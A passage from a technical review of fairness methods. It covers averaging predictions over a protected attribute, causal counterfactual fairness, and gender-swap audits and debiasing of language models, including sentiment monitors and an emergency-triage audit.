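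Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging and how much would follow from any method that stops the model from using the attribute.

Experiments on deletion alone have had mixed results. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it on four policy problems:

- In education crowdfunding, deletion reduced the disparities somewhat.
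- In predicting student outcomes, it also reduced them, with a moderate loss of precision.
- In housing safety, it had no effect on fairness or accuracy.
- In predicting the mental health needs of inmates, deleting race made the models slightly less fair on average.

*Themis-ml* (2017), which introduced a fairness toolkit, found that with logistic regression, deletion considerably reduced the gap between people under 25 and everyone else, but not the gap between foreign workers and everyone else. CAFP's largest reduction in the parity gap was also for logistic regression with age split at 25, so deletion might have achieved much of that reduction too.

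The missing baseline matters less for an operator that rents a model and can't retrain it, but the experiments don't show that averaging is worth the extra queries for anyone who can retrain.

### Old data and random test sets

The datasets are another weakness. Adult contains census records from 1994. According to Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset*, Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt published new datasets in 2021 to replace it, but both teams still used Adult. German has 1,000 people, so its results vary greatly from one random split to the next. With logistic regression, CAFP reduced the parity gap on German by 0.056 on average, while the gap before CAFP had a standard deviation of 0.081 across runs.

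Repeating the experiment 100 times gives a precise average for those 1,000 people but adds no data about anyone else, so the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about how CAFP would perform on other applicants.

The composition of the test set also affects the results. In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a random test set inherits the biases of the data it comes from. They propose testing a model on members of different groups who are otherwise comparable. On Adult, they could match 19% of the test set, and the parity gap within that subset was close to zero. Chen and colleagues and Arévalo and Oliva used random test sets, where a gap can reflect either the model's treatment of similar people or differences between the people themselves.

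*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional fairness methods with methods based on language models. The language-model methods appeared 36% to 138% fairer on test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome than on realistic ones. The comparison included FairMask, MAAT and MirrorFair, but not FairHOME or CAFP.

### Later comparisons

Chen and colleagues, like Arévalo and Oliva, tested their own methods, so comparisons by other researchers are valuable. *FairSelect* (2026) evaluated fairness methods singly and in combination, including their effects on intersectional subgroups. On synthetic data, the methods generally worked as intended. On a clinical prediction task, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others had no effect or made results worse.

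*FairRF* tests FairHOME itself, but the test is not fully independent because Federica Sarro is an author of both papers. The FairRF method searches over random forests, varying each candidate's settings and the percentage of protected attribute values flipped in its training data, from 10% to 100%. After 25 generations, it returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and statistical parity.

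D'Aloisio, Hort, Moussa and Sarro compared FairRF with FairHOME on the Adult, COMPAS and German datasets. For each pair of fairness and performance measures, they pooled the solutions from all the methods and counted how many of the unbeaten ones each method produced. FairHOME never had more unbeaten solutions than FairRF, and they conclude that FairRF outperforms it.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. FairRF can return many solutions per run and FairHOME returns one, so a simple count would favour FairRF. The paper describes both counting every solution and averaging FairRF's solutions when the other method returns only one, but it's unclear which applies here. The average-case parity measure is also a problem because its formula, as printed, averages the subgroups' approval rates instead of the differences between them, so a model that refused everyone would get a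 perfect score.

FairRF may still achieve smaller group gaps than FairHOME, because it can reverse the attribute's effect to offset a gap that comes through x, whereas FairHOME's averaging can only reduce the direct effect to zero. If FairRF flips half of the attribute's values at random, the attribute no longer carries any information, which is much like deleting it. If it flips more than half, the forest learns the attribute's effect in reverse. If it flips all of them, it becomes MirrorFair's mirror model.

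The drawback is that two people with the same x can again receive different decisions because of their sex or race. The comparison used only group measures, which would not detect this. The reversal also has little effect if the model hardly uses the attribute. On Adult, the parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.191 with an ordinary random forest to 0.164 with FairRF, which is consistent with the small effect that Arévalo and Oliva found there.

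## Should features that depend on the protected attribute be changed too?

Some of the differences in x that averaging leaves in place may be effects of the protected attribute. If employers pay women less than equally able men, a lender that ignores sex but looks at income passes that discrimination on. Another group of methods therefore changes x too, replacing the altered copy with a causal counterfactual, which for a female applicant is the record she would have had as a man.

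Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a definition. They start from a causal model, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives an equation for each effect. A minimal graph for lending is

sex (A) → income (x) ← hidden causes (U)

where U stands for everything else that determines income, such as skill, and repayment depends on x and U. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

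P(Ŷ = y with A set to a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y with A set to a′ | x, a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. Infer U from the person's record.
2. Change A and leave U as it is.
3. Recompute every feature that A influences, and run the new record through the model.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose monthly income in thousands of dollars is x = U + a, where a is 1 for men and 0 for women. A man then earns $1,000 more than a woman with the same U. The lender's model is f(x,a) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.08a. A woman who earns $3,000 has U = 3 and would have earned $4,000 as a man.

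| Record | Original score | Averaged over sex only | Averaged over causal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman earning $3,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Man earning $3,000 (her altered copy) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Man earning $4,000 (her causal counterfactual) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Averaging over sex brings the flip rate to zero, but the woman still scores 0.10 less than she would have as a man, so the averaged score is not counterfactually fair. The score in the last column closes that gap, but it is 0.10 higher than the score of a man with the same income.

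No useful score passes both tests here. A score passes the first only if it depends on income alone, and such a score passes the second only if it is the same at $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and so on.

The two tests can give very different results. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) trained blinded models, whose flip rate is zero, and tested them with causal counterfactuals. On simulated data, 59.5% of one model's negative predictions became positive when they changed both the attribute and the features it influences. On COMPAS, according to the causal models used, 28% to 39% of the black defendants predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

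Averaging over the attribute alone can even make a counterfactually fair model unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer whose customers of one race are more likely to drive red cars. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars and have more accidents, but aggressiveness doesn't differ by race. In a linear version of this example, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, a their race, and x = U + a their preference for red cars. If expected claims equal U, a regression on x and a learns the price x − a, which equals U. Subtracting a cancels the effect of race on x, and averaging over a while keeping x fixed removes this correction.

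A flip test would flag this model because changing a changes the price. Averaging over race with equal weights makes the price x − ½, so two equally aggressive drivers of different races pay prices that differ by 1. Something similar happens in one of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, where x = U + a, the outcome is x + U plus noise, and the best predictor is 2x − a. The predictions for the two versions of a person differ by 1 under that predictor and by 2 after averaging over a alone.

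Kusner and colleagues show that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, because those variables are the same in both versions of the person. In the lending example, this rules out income and leaves only U, which the lender has to estimate.

### Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness

Zhou and colleagues keep the original model and average its predictions, as the simpler ensembles do. Their method, Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness, has three steps:

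1. Generate the causal counterfactual x′ = G(x, a, 1−a), where G is a causal model of how the attribute affects the other features.
2. Compute f(x,a) and f(x′,1−a).
3. Return P(A=a) · f(x,a) + P(A=1−a) · f(x′,1−a).

The weights are the groups' shares of the population, which is also the usual choice in insurance. With groups of equal size, the woman in the example gets ½ (0.50 + 0.68) = 0.59. Leaving x unchanged in the first step reduces the method to averaging over the attribute. Unlike that simpler method, the full method requires the operator to know the applicant's sex, because an income of $3,000 implies U = 3 for a woman and U = 2 for a man.

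The theory makes two assumptions. The first is that A is independent of U, meaning the hidden causes have the same distribution in both groups. This can fail if, for example, only unusually skilled women apply for loans. Skill then differs between male and female applicants even if it doesn't differ between men and women in the population.

The second assumption is that x and U determine each other once A is known, which gives each person exactly one counterfactual. This fails for yes-or-no features such as home ownership. Some women who rent would have owned a home as men and others would not, and we can't tell which from the record. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be restrictive, but expect a strong relationship between x and U to be enough in practice.

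If G is correct, both versions of a person produce the same two scores with the same weights, so the result is counterfactually fair however bad f is. If f is also the most accurate unconstrained predictor, the weighted mean is the most accurate predictor that is counterfactually fair. To see why, take everyone with hidden causes u. Let m₀ and m₁ be their expected outcomes as women and as men, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of women and men. A fair predictor must give them all the same number c. The part of the mean squared error that depends on c is

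p₀ (c − m₀)² + p₁ (c − m₁)²

which is smallest at c = p₀m₀ + p₁m₁. This is the number the method returns, because the best unconstrained predictor gives m₀ for the woman's record and m₁ for the man's. Independence ensures that p₀ and p₁ are the same for every u. Zhou and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

At the best c, the expression equals p₀p₁(m₁ − m₀)². Since p₀p₁ is the variance of A, the extra error over the whole population is

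Var(A) · E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²]

Under the two assumptions, every counterfactually fair predictor loses at least this much accuracy. With groups of equal size and a difference of 0.2 in expected outcome, the loss is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. If one group is only 10% of the population, the loss falls to 0.0036, but the small group's predictions move by 0.18 and the large group's by only 0.02.

### When the counterfactual is only an estimate

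Nobody can observe what a particular woman would have earned as a man, so G always contains some error. Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of this error on the predictions. If changing x by one unit changes f by at most L, and every estimated counterfactual is within ε of the true one, then the average difference between the two versions' predictions is at most Lε.

In the lending example, L is 0.1 per thousand dollars. Suppose the lender estimates the effect of sex on income as $500 instead of $1,000, so ε is 0.5. The woman now gets ½ (0.50 + 0.63) = 0.565, and her true male counterpart gets ½ (0.68 + 0.55) = 0.615. The difference of 0.05 equals Lε. If the lender estimates the effect as zero, ε is 1 and the difference is 0.10, the same as when it averages over sex only. So a rough estimate in the right direction can produce a smaller difference than leaving income unchanged, but an estimate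 of more than $2,000 would produce a larger one.

The bound is hard to use in practice because ε is the largest error for any person, which the operator can't measure. It also doesn't cover decision trees or approvals, which change in jumps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, averaging each over five runs. They compared it with two other methods, one that predicts from U alone and one that averages the features of the two versions before predicting. With the true counterfactuals, it was perfectly fair and had a lower error than the other two. It also did best when they added random noise to the counterfactuals. When they added a constant error of 0.001 instead, it was still the most accurate, but the other two were fairer.

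They also found that f itself causes part of the damage. A model trained on real records may perform badly on estimated counterfactuals that look different. They therefore train f on both each record and its estimated counterfactual, with the same outcome for both. This version had lower error and was fairer than the rivals on simulated law students. A neural network had generated these students from real data so that their counterfactuals were known. A similar test based on Adult showed the same trend. But this approach requires retraining or fine-tuning the model.

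Zhou and colleagues plot these results without error bars. In a later paper, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) give numerical results for the same method, comparing it with the same two alternatives over ten random splits of the data.

| Task | No correction | Predict from U alone | Average the features | Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
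| Simulated regression, mean squared error | 0.377 | 1.112 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
| Simulated classification, accuracy | 0.730 | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.571 |
| Law school grades, mean squared error | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.828 |

Without correction, the average difference between the two versions' predictions was 1.219 in the simulated regression and 0.723 for law school grades. All three methods reduced it to zero, as they must when the same causal model is used to generate the counterfactuals and evaluate the result. The 0.070 increase in error for law school grades is about what the formula for added error gives if 16% of the students belong to the smaller racial group.

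The simulated tasks show that the loss in predictive performance can be much larger. In the regression, the error more than doubled. In the classification, Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness was the least accurate method. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an optimal model and measures cross-entropy, because Guldogan and colleagues used a linear model and measured accuracy.

### Fair ranges and fair ranks

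Guldogan and colleagues apply the averaging idea to conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets of plausible outcomes that contain the true one for a chosen share of people, such as 90%. Conformal prediction decides whether an outcome belongs in the set by scoring how badly it fits the model's prediction. Guldogan and colleagues average this score over both versions of the person, so both get the same set and the 90% guarantee still holds.

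For law school grades, this increased the average range length from 2.85 to 3.11. Simply merging the two versions' ranges would have increased it to 3.57. When the estimated hidden causes were noisy, the two versions' ranges no longer matched exactly, but the mismatch was only 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.405 for ordinary conformal prediction. But the underlying predictions don't change, so a law school that ranked applicants by predicted grade would still treat the two versions of an applicant differently.

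Generali Lince and colleagues drop the requirement that each person has a single counterfactual. In their example, a student's coursework depends on sex, ability and luck. They group students by estimated ability, then rank the predicted grades of women and men separately within each group. A woman at the 70th percentile among women in her group receives the average of the group's 70th-percentile predictions for women and men, weighted by each sex's share of the population. The method requires neither retraining nor calibration data with outcomes.

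They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks at least as fast as n to the power of −1/3, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of people in the calibration data. Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as many people. They also prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in general.

An operator can also move the predictions only partway. Using the midpoint between the original and the fair prediction halves the differences between groups at each ability level, but adds only a quarter of the squared error that the full change would add, because the extra error grows with the square of the distance that the predictions move.

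The law school results depend heavily on how students' ability is estimated. With a standard causal model, the method removed 99% of the unfairness between black and white students and raised the prediction error by 5%. With a neural network's estimate of ability, it removed 80% and raised the error by 0.2%. Each test measured unfairness using its own ability estimate, so the results don't show which estimate is right. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias may persist if the estimate is poor or still reflects the protected attribute.

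### Shifting correlated features without a causal model

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler way to change x in a variant of FairHOME. They used linear regressions to predict each of the other features from the protected attributes. When they changed someone's sex or race, they shifted the other features by the amounts the regressions predicted.

| Result over 24 tasks | Protected attributes only | Correlated features too |
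|---|---|---|
| Change in worst-case parity gap | −40.7% | −61.3% |
| Change in worst-case average odds gap | −47.2% | −45.8% |
| Change in worst-case equal opportunity gap | −47.8% | −41.2% |
| Cases that beat the trade-off baseline | 87.7% | 80.4% |

The variant brings approval rates closer together but does less to equalize true-positive rates, and it beats the baseline less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that it adjusts some features too much or adds noise, and they left it out of the default method.

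Regression measures correlation, which may not reflect an effect of the protected attribute. In the earlier simulated insurance portfolio, women are 10 years younger than men on average. Adjusting age by regression would make the male copy of every woman 10 years older, although being a man does not make anyone older. Regression gives the right shift if the attribute is independent of U and adds the same amount to everyone's x, as in the income example. Regression works badly for categories such as "husband" and "wife", where adding a fraction has no clear meaning.

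Better counterfactuals might not close the equal opportunity gap. Suppose everyone who earns more than $3,500 repays and nobody else does, and the original model predicts this perfectly, so it has no equal opportunity gap. A counterfactually fair lender must treat a man who earns $4,000 like a woman who earns $3,000. It can approve both and lose money on the woman, or refuse both and turn away a man who would have repaid. Refusing both lowers the true-positive rate for men only.

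### Who decides which influences are unfair?

Kusner and colleagues accept that even a perfect prediction can be unfair. In one of their examples, a prejudiced employer refuses to hire a qualified person, who then defaults on a loan because they have no job. Their definition bars the lender from using the resulting difference in default risk. They argue that equal opportunity may be an inadequate standard when the protected attribute affects the outcome itself.

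Others may object that the lender did not cause the discrimination and should not have to make loans it expects to lose money on. More data cannot settle this, because both sides can agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about who should bear the cost.

Averaging over the protected attribute alone treats only its direct influence on the score as unfair, while Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness treats every influence as unfair, including those that run through income, occupation or education. Kusner and colleagues also mention intermediate versions of their definition that permit some paths. For example, a lender could recompute income to remove unequal pay but leave the applicant's occupation unchanged. In the Berkeley admissions case, the equivalent choice is whether to assume that a woman's male counterfactual would apply to the same department.

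In *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) divide the work between experts and a decision-maker. The experts describe what causes what, and don't need to know anything about fairness. The decision-maker chooses which variables are sensitive and is responsible for that choice. Kusner and colleagues also take the list of protected attributes as given, but add that it should normally include the causes of those attributes. For instance, if race is protected, the mother's race should be too.

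### When causal models disagree

Experts may also disagree about the arrows, and a majority vote doesn't always produce a usable graph. Suppose three experts each draw two arrows:

- Expert 1: occupation → hours and hours → health.
- Expert 2: hours → health and health → occupation.
- Expert 3: health → occupation and occupation → hours.

Each arrow gets two of three votes, but together the arrows form a circle, which these causal models do not allow. Zennaro and Ivanovska cite a theorem showing that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can at once accept every possible set of expert graphs, always avoid circles, judge each arrow without bias and only by the votes on it, and prevent any single expert from controlling the result.

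They no longer require each arrow to be judged separately. Their procedure starts with the arrows closest to the prediction and skips any that would complete a cycle. It then removes the protected attributes and everything they influence. This guarantees counterfactual fairness under the pooled graph but may discard most of the useful features.

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs. Data can rule out some of them, but usually more than one remains, because different graphs can imply the same statistical patterns. Valério and colleagues therefore run a graph-finding algorithm on 100 random resamples of the data and repeat the fairness test with every graph it finds. The table shows their simulated example, in which the model uses two features, x₁ and x₂. The switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive in the causal counterfactual.

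| Assumption given to the algorithm | Average switch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| Nothing influences the protected attribute | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| The protected attribute does not influence x₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| The protected attribute does not influence x₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

The same model appears very unfair or almost perfectly fair depending on one assumption. The narrow range in the third row means only that the graphs give similar results once the researchers have ruled out an influence on x₁. It doesn't make the result in that row more trustworthy.

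Published analyses of COMPAS disagree in a similar way. Valério and colleagues let race influence features such as prior convictions, and concluded with high confidence that their models were counterfactually unfair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a graph with no causal path from race to the COMPAS risk score. It estimates that African-American defendants are 23 to 27 percentage points more likely to receive a high score, entirely because of factors associated with race rather than any effect of race. Under that graph, changing a defendant's race would not change the score, so the score would satisfy Kusner and colleagues' definition despite the gap.

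An operator with several plausible causal graphs can compute the plug-in prediction under each and see which decisions change. Choosing one prediction is harder, because a score that is fair under one graph is generally unfair under another. Valério and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva that reaches a compromise by penalizing unfairness under several causal models at once. The method achieves only approximate fairness, and the operator must control the model's training to use it.

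## Does the approach carry over to free text and language models?

A loan record has a single entry for sex, so an altered copy needs only one change. A résumé, a film review or a doctor's note can reveal a person's sex through a first name, a title, pronouns and nouns such as "daughter", and an altered copy must change all of them consistently. Combining the outputs can also be harder, because a language model may return several paragraphs instead of a label or a number, and there is no obvious way to average paragraphs.

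### Changing a person's sex in a text

Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, describe a program that makes altered copies to test sentiment models, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. It works in four steps:

1. Find the words that name people.
2. Link each name to the pronouns and other expressions that refer to the same person.
3. Replace the linked words with placeholders, which turns the text into a template.
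4. Fill all of a person's placeholders with words of one gender.

The male copy of "Maria lost her keys, so Paul drove her home" is "James lost his keys, so Paul drove him home." The linking step leaves Paul unchanged. The first "her" becomes "his" and the second becomes "him", so a program that swaps words from a fixed list will get one of them wrong. BiasFinder labels each word's part of speech, which usually identifies the right replacement. Errors in finding or linking names still produce nonsense, such as a man who "speaks to herself".

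Names cause a different problem because they indicate more than sex. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. Replacing "Keisha" with "Connor" changes the apparent race as well as the sex. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the new name from the same racial group, but two names from one group may still suggest different social classes.

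Some facts make sense for only one sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of language models in emergency medicine, made no altered copies for patients with pregnancy-related, testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints. An auditor can leave these patients out, but a hospital has to assess them and would have to use the real record alone, like the insurer whose customer has a degree from a girls' college.

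Random names also weaken the guarantee of equal treatment. In a table, a woman and a man with the same x produce the same set of inputs. In text, the woman's set might contain "Keisha" and "DeShawn", and the man's "Andre" and "Aaliyah", so the two can get different results. The operator can restore the guarantee by replacing each person's real name with every name in the same fixed list of male and female names, one at a time.

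Even a perfect swap of names and pronouns leaves other clues to gender in place. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An ensemble that swaps only names, titles and pronouns would leave the part of the gap due to the descriptions.

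The researchers inserted those descriptions themselves, but real résumés contain similar clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés written for the Singapore job market. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities. Résumés with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with markers of Malay or Indian women. Swapping an explicit mention of sex or race does not change these proxies.

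### BiasRV: checking a model while it runs

Yang, Asyrofi and Lo (2021), in *BiasRV*, used BiasFinder to monitor a sentiment model in operation. For each incoming text, BiasRV makes 30 male and 30 female copies and compares the shares that the model rates as positive. It raises an alarm unless

|pos_F − pos_M| ≤ α

where α is 0.10 by default.

In one example, the model rated a review of a horror film by the musician Dee Snider as positive. The rating stayed positive when each of 30 male names replaced his, but became negative with each of 30 female names. Testing male replacements too was good practice, because otherwise the change in rating might have come from removing a celebrity's name rather than from changing the sex.

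Checking every copy is slow, so BiasRV first samples up to four copies of each gender and runs the full check only if their ratings disagree. This shortcut missed 6.7% of the biased predictions but cut the overhead of analysing the copies by 73.81%, from 6.8 times the time needed to analyse the original text to about 1.8 times.

The 6.7% is less informative than it looks because it is based on only 15 biased predictions, of which the shortcut missed about one. Yang and colleagues ran the monitor on 25,000 film reviews, but only 3,042 contained names or pronouns that it could change, and it found the 15 biased predictions among those.

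How often the shortcut fails depends on the size of the bias. It cannot miss a case like the Snider review. Suppose instead that the model rates all 30 male copies and 26 of the 30 female copies as positive, a gap of 0.13. The chance that four randomly chosen female copies are all positive is

(26 × 25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) = 0.55

so the shortcut would miss this case more than half the time. If only 15 female copies were positive, it would miss the case 5% of the time.

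When BiasRV detects bias, it returns the model's original rating with a warning and doesn't correct it. The operator could combine the ratings that BiasRV has already collected, but a vote on the Snider review would be tied at 30 to 30. Averaging the model's probabilities would usually avoid a tie.

### Which outputs can be combined?

The operator can average probabilities and salaries and put yes-or-no answers to a vote, as with tabular models. Ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 need a rounding rule. If a model gives the female version of a patient a 3 and the male version a 2, the average is 2.5, and the hospital must decide in advance whether to round towards the more urgent level. The operator can combine ranked lists of job titles by averaging each title's position.

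Each version of the input should go to the model in a separate request. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave sets of four applications, identical except for the names, to five recent models and asked for a ranking. The models tied the candidates every time, and did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. Putting all versions in one request may therefore hide the dependence on the protected attribute that the ensemble is supposed to offset.

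If a model calls a candidate "warm" in one recommendation and "decisive" in another after the candidate's sex is changed in the input, the two texts can't be averaged as numbers can. The operator could pick one, but it would still be a text written for one sex. Asking a model to merge them would add another step that may be biased. The operator can avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities that the language model assigns to every possible next word, before each word is chosen.

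### Trials of swapping and averaging

Only a few experiments have applied swap-and-average directly to language models, and they used models that are now old. In the earliest one described here, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, 2019) studied a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake." The system used ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They ran ELMo on the original sentence and on a gender-swapped copy, then averaged the two sets of numbers.

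| Method | Score when the pronoun fits the stereotype | Score when it doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| Averaging, best version | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 |
| Retraining on original and swapped texts | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 |

These are the harder sentences, where grammar gives no clue to the answer. On the easier ones, averaging cut the gap from 7.1 to 1.1, about as much as retraining did. Part of the gap probably remained because the system also used word representations that did not come from ELMo, and these still contained information about the real pronoun. If every input had been averaged, "he" and "she" would have led to the same answer.

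Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, averaged next-word probabilities in GPT-2, an early text generator. Their method needs one extra step, because some of the words in the output are themselves gendered. If the model continues a text about a woman, averaging in the probabilities for the male version would make "father" more likely. The method therefore swaps gendered words back before averaging:

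f̂(w | prompt) = ½ [P(w | prompt) + P(w′ | swapped prompt)]

Here w′ is the gendered counterpart of the word w, so "mother" becomes "father", while a neutral word such as "nurse" stays the same. If the model gives "mother" a probability of 0.10 after the female prompt and "father" 0.06 after the male one, each gets 0.08 after its own prompt. The program then picks a word, adds it to one prompt and its counterpart to the other, and repeats. The operator needs access to the probabilities and has to run the model once per version of the prompt for every word.

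The researchers generated 500 short texts for each group and task, and used a classifier to rate the regard each text showed for the group. Averaging narrowed the differences in regard between men and women, black and white people, and gay and straight people, and hardly affected how well GPT-2 predicted ordinary text. Small differences remained, but these came from the classifier, which sometimes rated a sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight".

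*All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models* (Banerjee, Java and colleagues, 2023) compares plain averaging with the paper's own method, CAFIE. The benchmark score combines freedom from stereotypes with language quality, and 100 is ideal. For gender, GPT-2 Large scored 60.13 unmodified, 65.52 with plain averaging and 77.32 with CAFIE.

CAFIE's higher score doesn't show that it treats the groups more equally. Let Δ be a word's probability under the real prompt minus its probability under the swapped one. CAFIE multiplies the word's original probability by

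tanh(−λΔ) + 1

and then mixes in a little of the original probability, with a weight of 1 − α. With λ = 1,000 and α = 0.99, values that Banerjee and colleagues used in their experiments, the multiplier is close to 0 for any word that is noticeably more likely under the real prompt, and close to 2 for any word that is noticeably less likely. The table applies the formula to two invented cases, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

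| Next word | Original, woman | Original, man | Plain average, both | CAFIE, woman | CAFIE, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.080 |
| doctor | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.001 |

Plain averaging gives the two prompts the same prediction, whereas CAFIE reverses the stereotype. CAFIE's correction is gentler when the probabilities differ only slightly, which may be why it did not overshoot on this benchmark overall. But on another benchmark, it turned one model's preference for gender stereotypes into a preference for the opposite. The benchmark score also depends heavily on α, falling to 72.76 at α = 0.999 and 61.47 at α = 1.

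*Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to Equi-Tuning, found that plain averaging without further training can perform poorly on tasks such as image classification. It suggests that a model handles some versions of an input better than others, so averaging mixes good results with bad ones. For text, it proposes keeping only the version that the regard classifier rates highest and swapping its gendered words back. Both groups then get the same text apart from those words, but the outcome depends on a classifier that the earlier paper found to be slightly biased.

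None of these trials tested a current language model on decisions such as hiring or triage. The evidence on those decisions comes from audits, which swap the protected attribute and count how many answers change but don't combine the answers.

### Triage decisions under a gender swap

The EQUITRIAGE audit is one of the largest of its kind. Young and Matthews used records from a Boston hospital to write short patient descriptions, then asked five language models to rate each patient's urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5. They made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and collected 374,275 ratings under four sets of instructions. In the "blind" condition, they removed the name, gender and age.

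The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the male version did.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
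| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Blinding almost eliminated the flips for Gemini, leaving 0.5%. The remainder is probably noise, because when Young and Matthews sent Gemini 499 descriptions twice without changing them, it changed its rating for two, or 0.4%.

The flips that remain in the other models after blinding are more simply explained by noise than by a failure of blinding. The two versions of a patient differ only in name and gender, so the texts should be identical once these are removed. Any remaining flips must then come from the model giving different answers to the same text. On this reading, noise alone gives DeepSeek a flip rate of about 12%, and most of its flips under the gender swap may have little to do with gender. The ratio of 2.15 is still evidence of bias, because noise would favour neither sex. Young and Matthews measured repeatability only for Gemini,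 so they could not separate noise from bias in the other models.

Noise also breaks the guarantee of a zero flip rate. The proof for tabular models assumes that f always returns the same score for the same input. If it doesn't, two patients with matching records can get different combined ratings. Averaging more answers makes this less common but doesn't rule it out.

Group measures would not have revealed the problem in DeepSeek. The shares of male and female patients that the model rated as urgent differed by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the 5-point limit that the researchers had set in advance. But among patients with chest pain, the female version got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

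Instructions to the models did not reliably reduce bias. Telling them to ignore demographics left Gemini's flip rate at 11.7% and raised Mistral's to 34.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rates of four of the five models and made all five agree less with the hospital's ratings.

### Names, gender and age

Young and Matthews then tried to find out which detail mattered, using the two models that most clearly put women at a disadvantage.

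| Change to the description | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

In DeepSeek, changing the stated gender was enough to disadvantage women, and changing the name as well made the effect stronger. In Gemini, women were at a disadvantage only when both were changed. An operator who swaps "female" for "male" but leaves "Keisha" in place would therefore miss part of the effect in both models.

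Gemini's rating changed more often when only one detail changed than when both did, which is odd. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender stabilize the prediction. However, they ran the additional Gemini tests through a different cloud service and apparently compared the results with ratings from the original service, so some of the flips may come from that change.

They also conclude that age carries some of DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender and 1.00 when they removed age too. These figures are not comparable, because the first comes from comparing a description without gender to the original, which includes it, and the second from comparing two descriptions that both omit it. A woman and her male copy are also the same age, so age alone can't bias DeepSeek's output towards either of them.

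There is better evidence that the effect of gender varies with age. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those over 65. Averaging over gender would account for this variation, because both versions of a patient have the same age and the correction can differ between patients.

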